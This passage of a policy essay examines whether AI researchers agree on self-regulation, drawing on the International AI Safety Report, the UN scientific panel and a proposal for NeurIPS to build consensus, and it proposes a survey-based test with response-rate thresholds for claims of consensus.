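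In the report, Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion "varies greatly" on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. They also note that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI replaces.

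Some of the report's findings are relevant to self-regulation but don't settle the debate over it. Most measures for managing the risks are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are making some of them legal requirements. The pace of development can also push companies to put speed first, and a critic of self-regulation can fairly cite that pressure as a premise. But the report also describes an "evidence dilemma" that gives governments reason for caution either way. They may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

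Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, goes further when speaking personally. He told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". It would be a mistake to cite his opinion as the finding of an international panel.

The newer body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", the formula that the IPCC also uses. The report's central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This suggests that safeguards have to improve, but the improvements could come from companies, governments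 or both.

Bengio is also a co-chair of this panel. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that in September 2026 he distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still disagree. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027. Under its mandate, the panel could report whether researchers agree that voluntary commitments have failed, but it could not recommend a law.

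### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, thinks these panels leave a gap. Many people produce evidence about AI, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but no established process helps researchers reach agreement on disputed policy questions. Bommasani proposes that the NeurIPS conference lead one. He made the proposal before the UN panel was formed, though a footnote adds that the panel's function was still unclear.

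The case for NeurIPS is that it brings together more of the field than anyone else can. Over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and its prestige would help researchers be heard. Bommasani considers government AI summits too political for the job. The American vice president spoke about the full range of AI risks at the first summit, in 2023, but a new vice president said at the third, in 2025, that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

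Bommasani suggests starting with experiments that need few resources: a year-round working group, a track for papers that help build consensus, and conference debates with surveys before and after. These surveys would show whether discussion changes researchers' minds, which no existing survey on regulation can show.

Bommasani answers two predictable objections. Many researchers will say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that its peer review already shapes what the field regards as established. Others will say that AI researchers disagree too much, but climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before years of work led them to agree, and people who differ on large questions can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty.

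The conference's dependence on industry is a harder problem. AI companies help fund NeurIPS, and their employees attend in large numbers and hold some of its leadership positions. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, as they do in peer review. But those rules work by keeping a few people away from a few papers, and a large part of the conference would have a conflict on a question such as compulsory audits. Under Miller's third condition, outsiders could then reasonably suspect any consensus that suited the companies.

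A successful process would still leave the main question open. Bommasani chose questions that depend heavily on technical expertise, such as which tests of AI models are sound and whether a law should identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Bommasani explicitly sets aside the question of whether regulating AI now is good, as one that depends on broader ideology. Agreement on the technical points would still help by distinguishing researchers who oppose a bill because its threshold is crude from those who oppose regulation itself.

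### A test for claims of consensus

Miller requires "very wide" agreement but gives no percentage, and any exact figure is partly arbitrary. The following test is strict enough to be worth passing. Someone who says that AI researchers agree about self-regulation should be able to point to:

1. A defined group. For example, everyone who has published at least two papers at leading AI conferences in the past three years, together with the technical staff of frontier developers, whether or not they publish. The results should show academics and company staff separately, and a majority of each should agree.
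2. A stated proposition. It should make one claim and name who must do what, such as "The law should require independent safety audits of the most capable AI models before release." People who are neutral or unsure count as not agreeing.
3. A threshold. At least 80% of the whole group should agree, so that supporters outnumber everyone else by four to one.
4. An acceptable response rate. At least 30% of those invited should answer, and the result should stay above the threshold even if the people who did not answer are 20 points less likely to agree.

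The 20-point difference is about as large as the largest gaps between university and industry researchers, so it allows for a big difference without assuming the worst case. If a share *r* of those invited respond, and a share *s* of the respondents agree, the estimate for the whole group under this assumption is *s* − 0.2 × (1 − *r*). The table shows how large *s* must be for the estimate to reach 80%.

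| Share of invited people who answer | Agreement needed among them |
|---|---|
| 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 15% | 97% |
| 4% | 99% |

The minimum response rate is 30% because, below that, respondents would have to be almost unanimous to show a consensus, and a few careless answers could decide the result. Reaching 30% is difficult but possible. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, notes that it is hard to get scientists to answer direct questions, yet Doran and Zimmerman reached 31%.

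At that rate, the test requires 94% agreement. The 82% of all Earth scientists who thought human activity was a significant factor would fall short, while the 97.4% of climate specialists would pass if their response rate was the same. They would pass narrowly, because with 77 people the true share could be as low as about 91% by chance.
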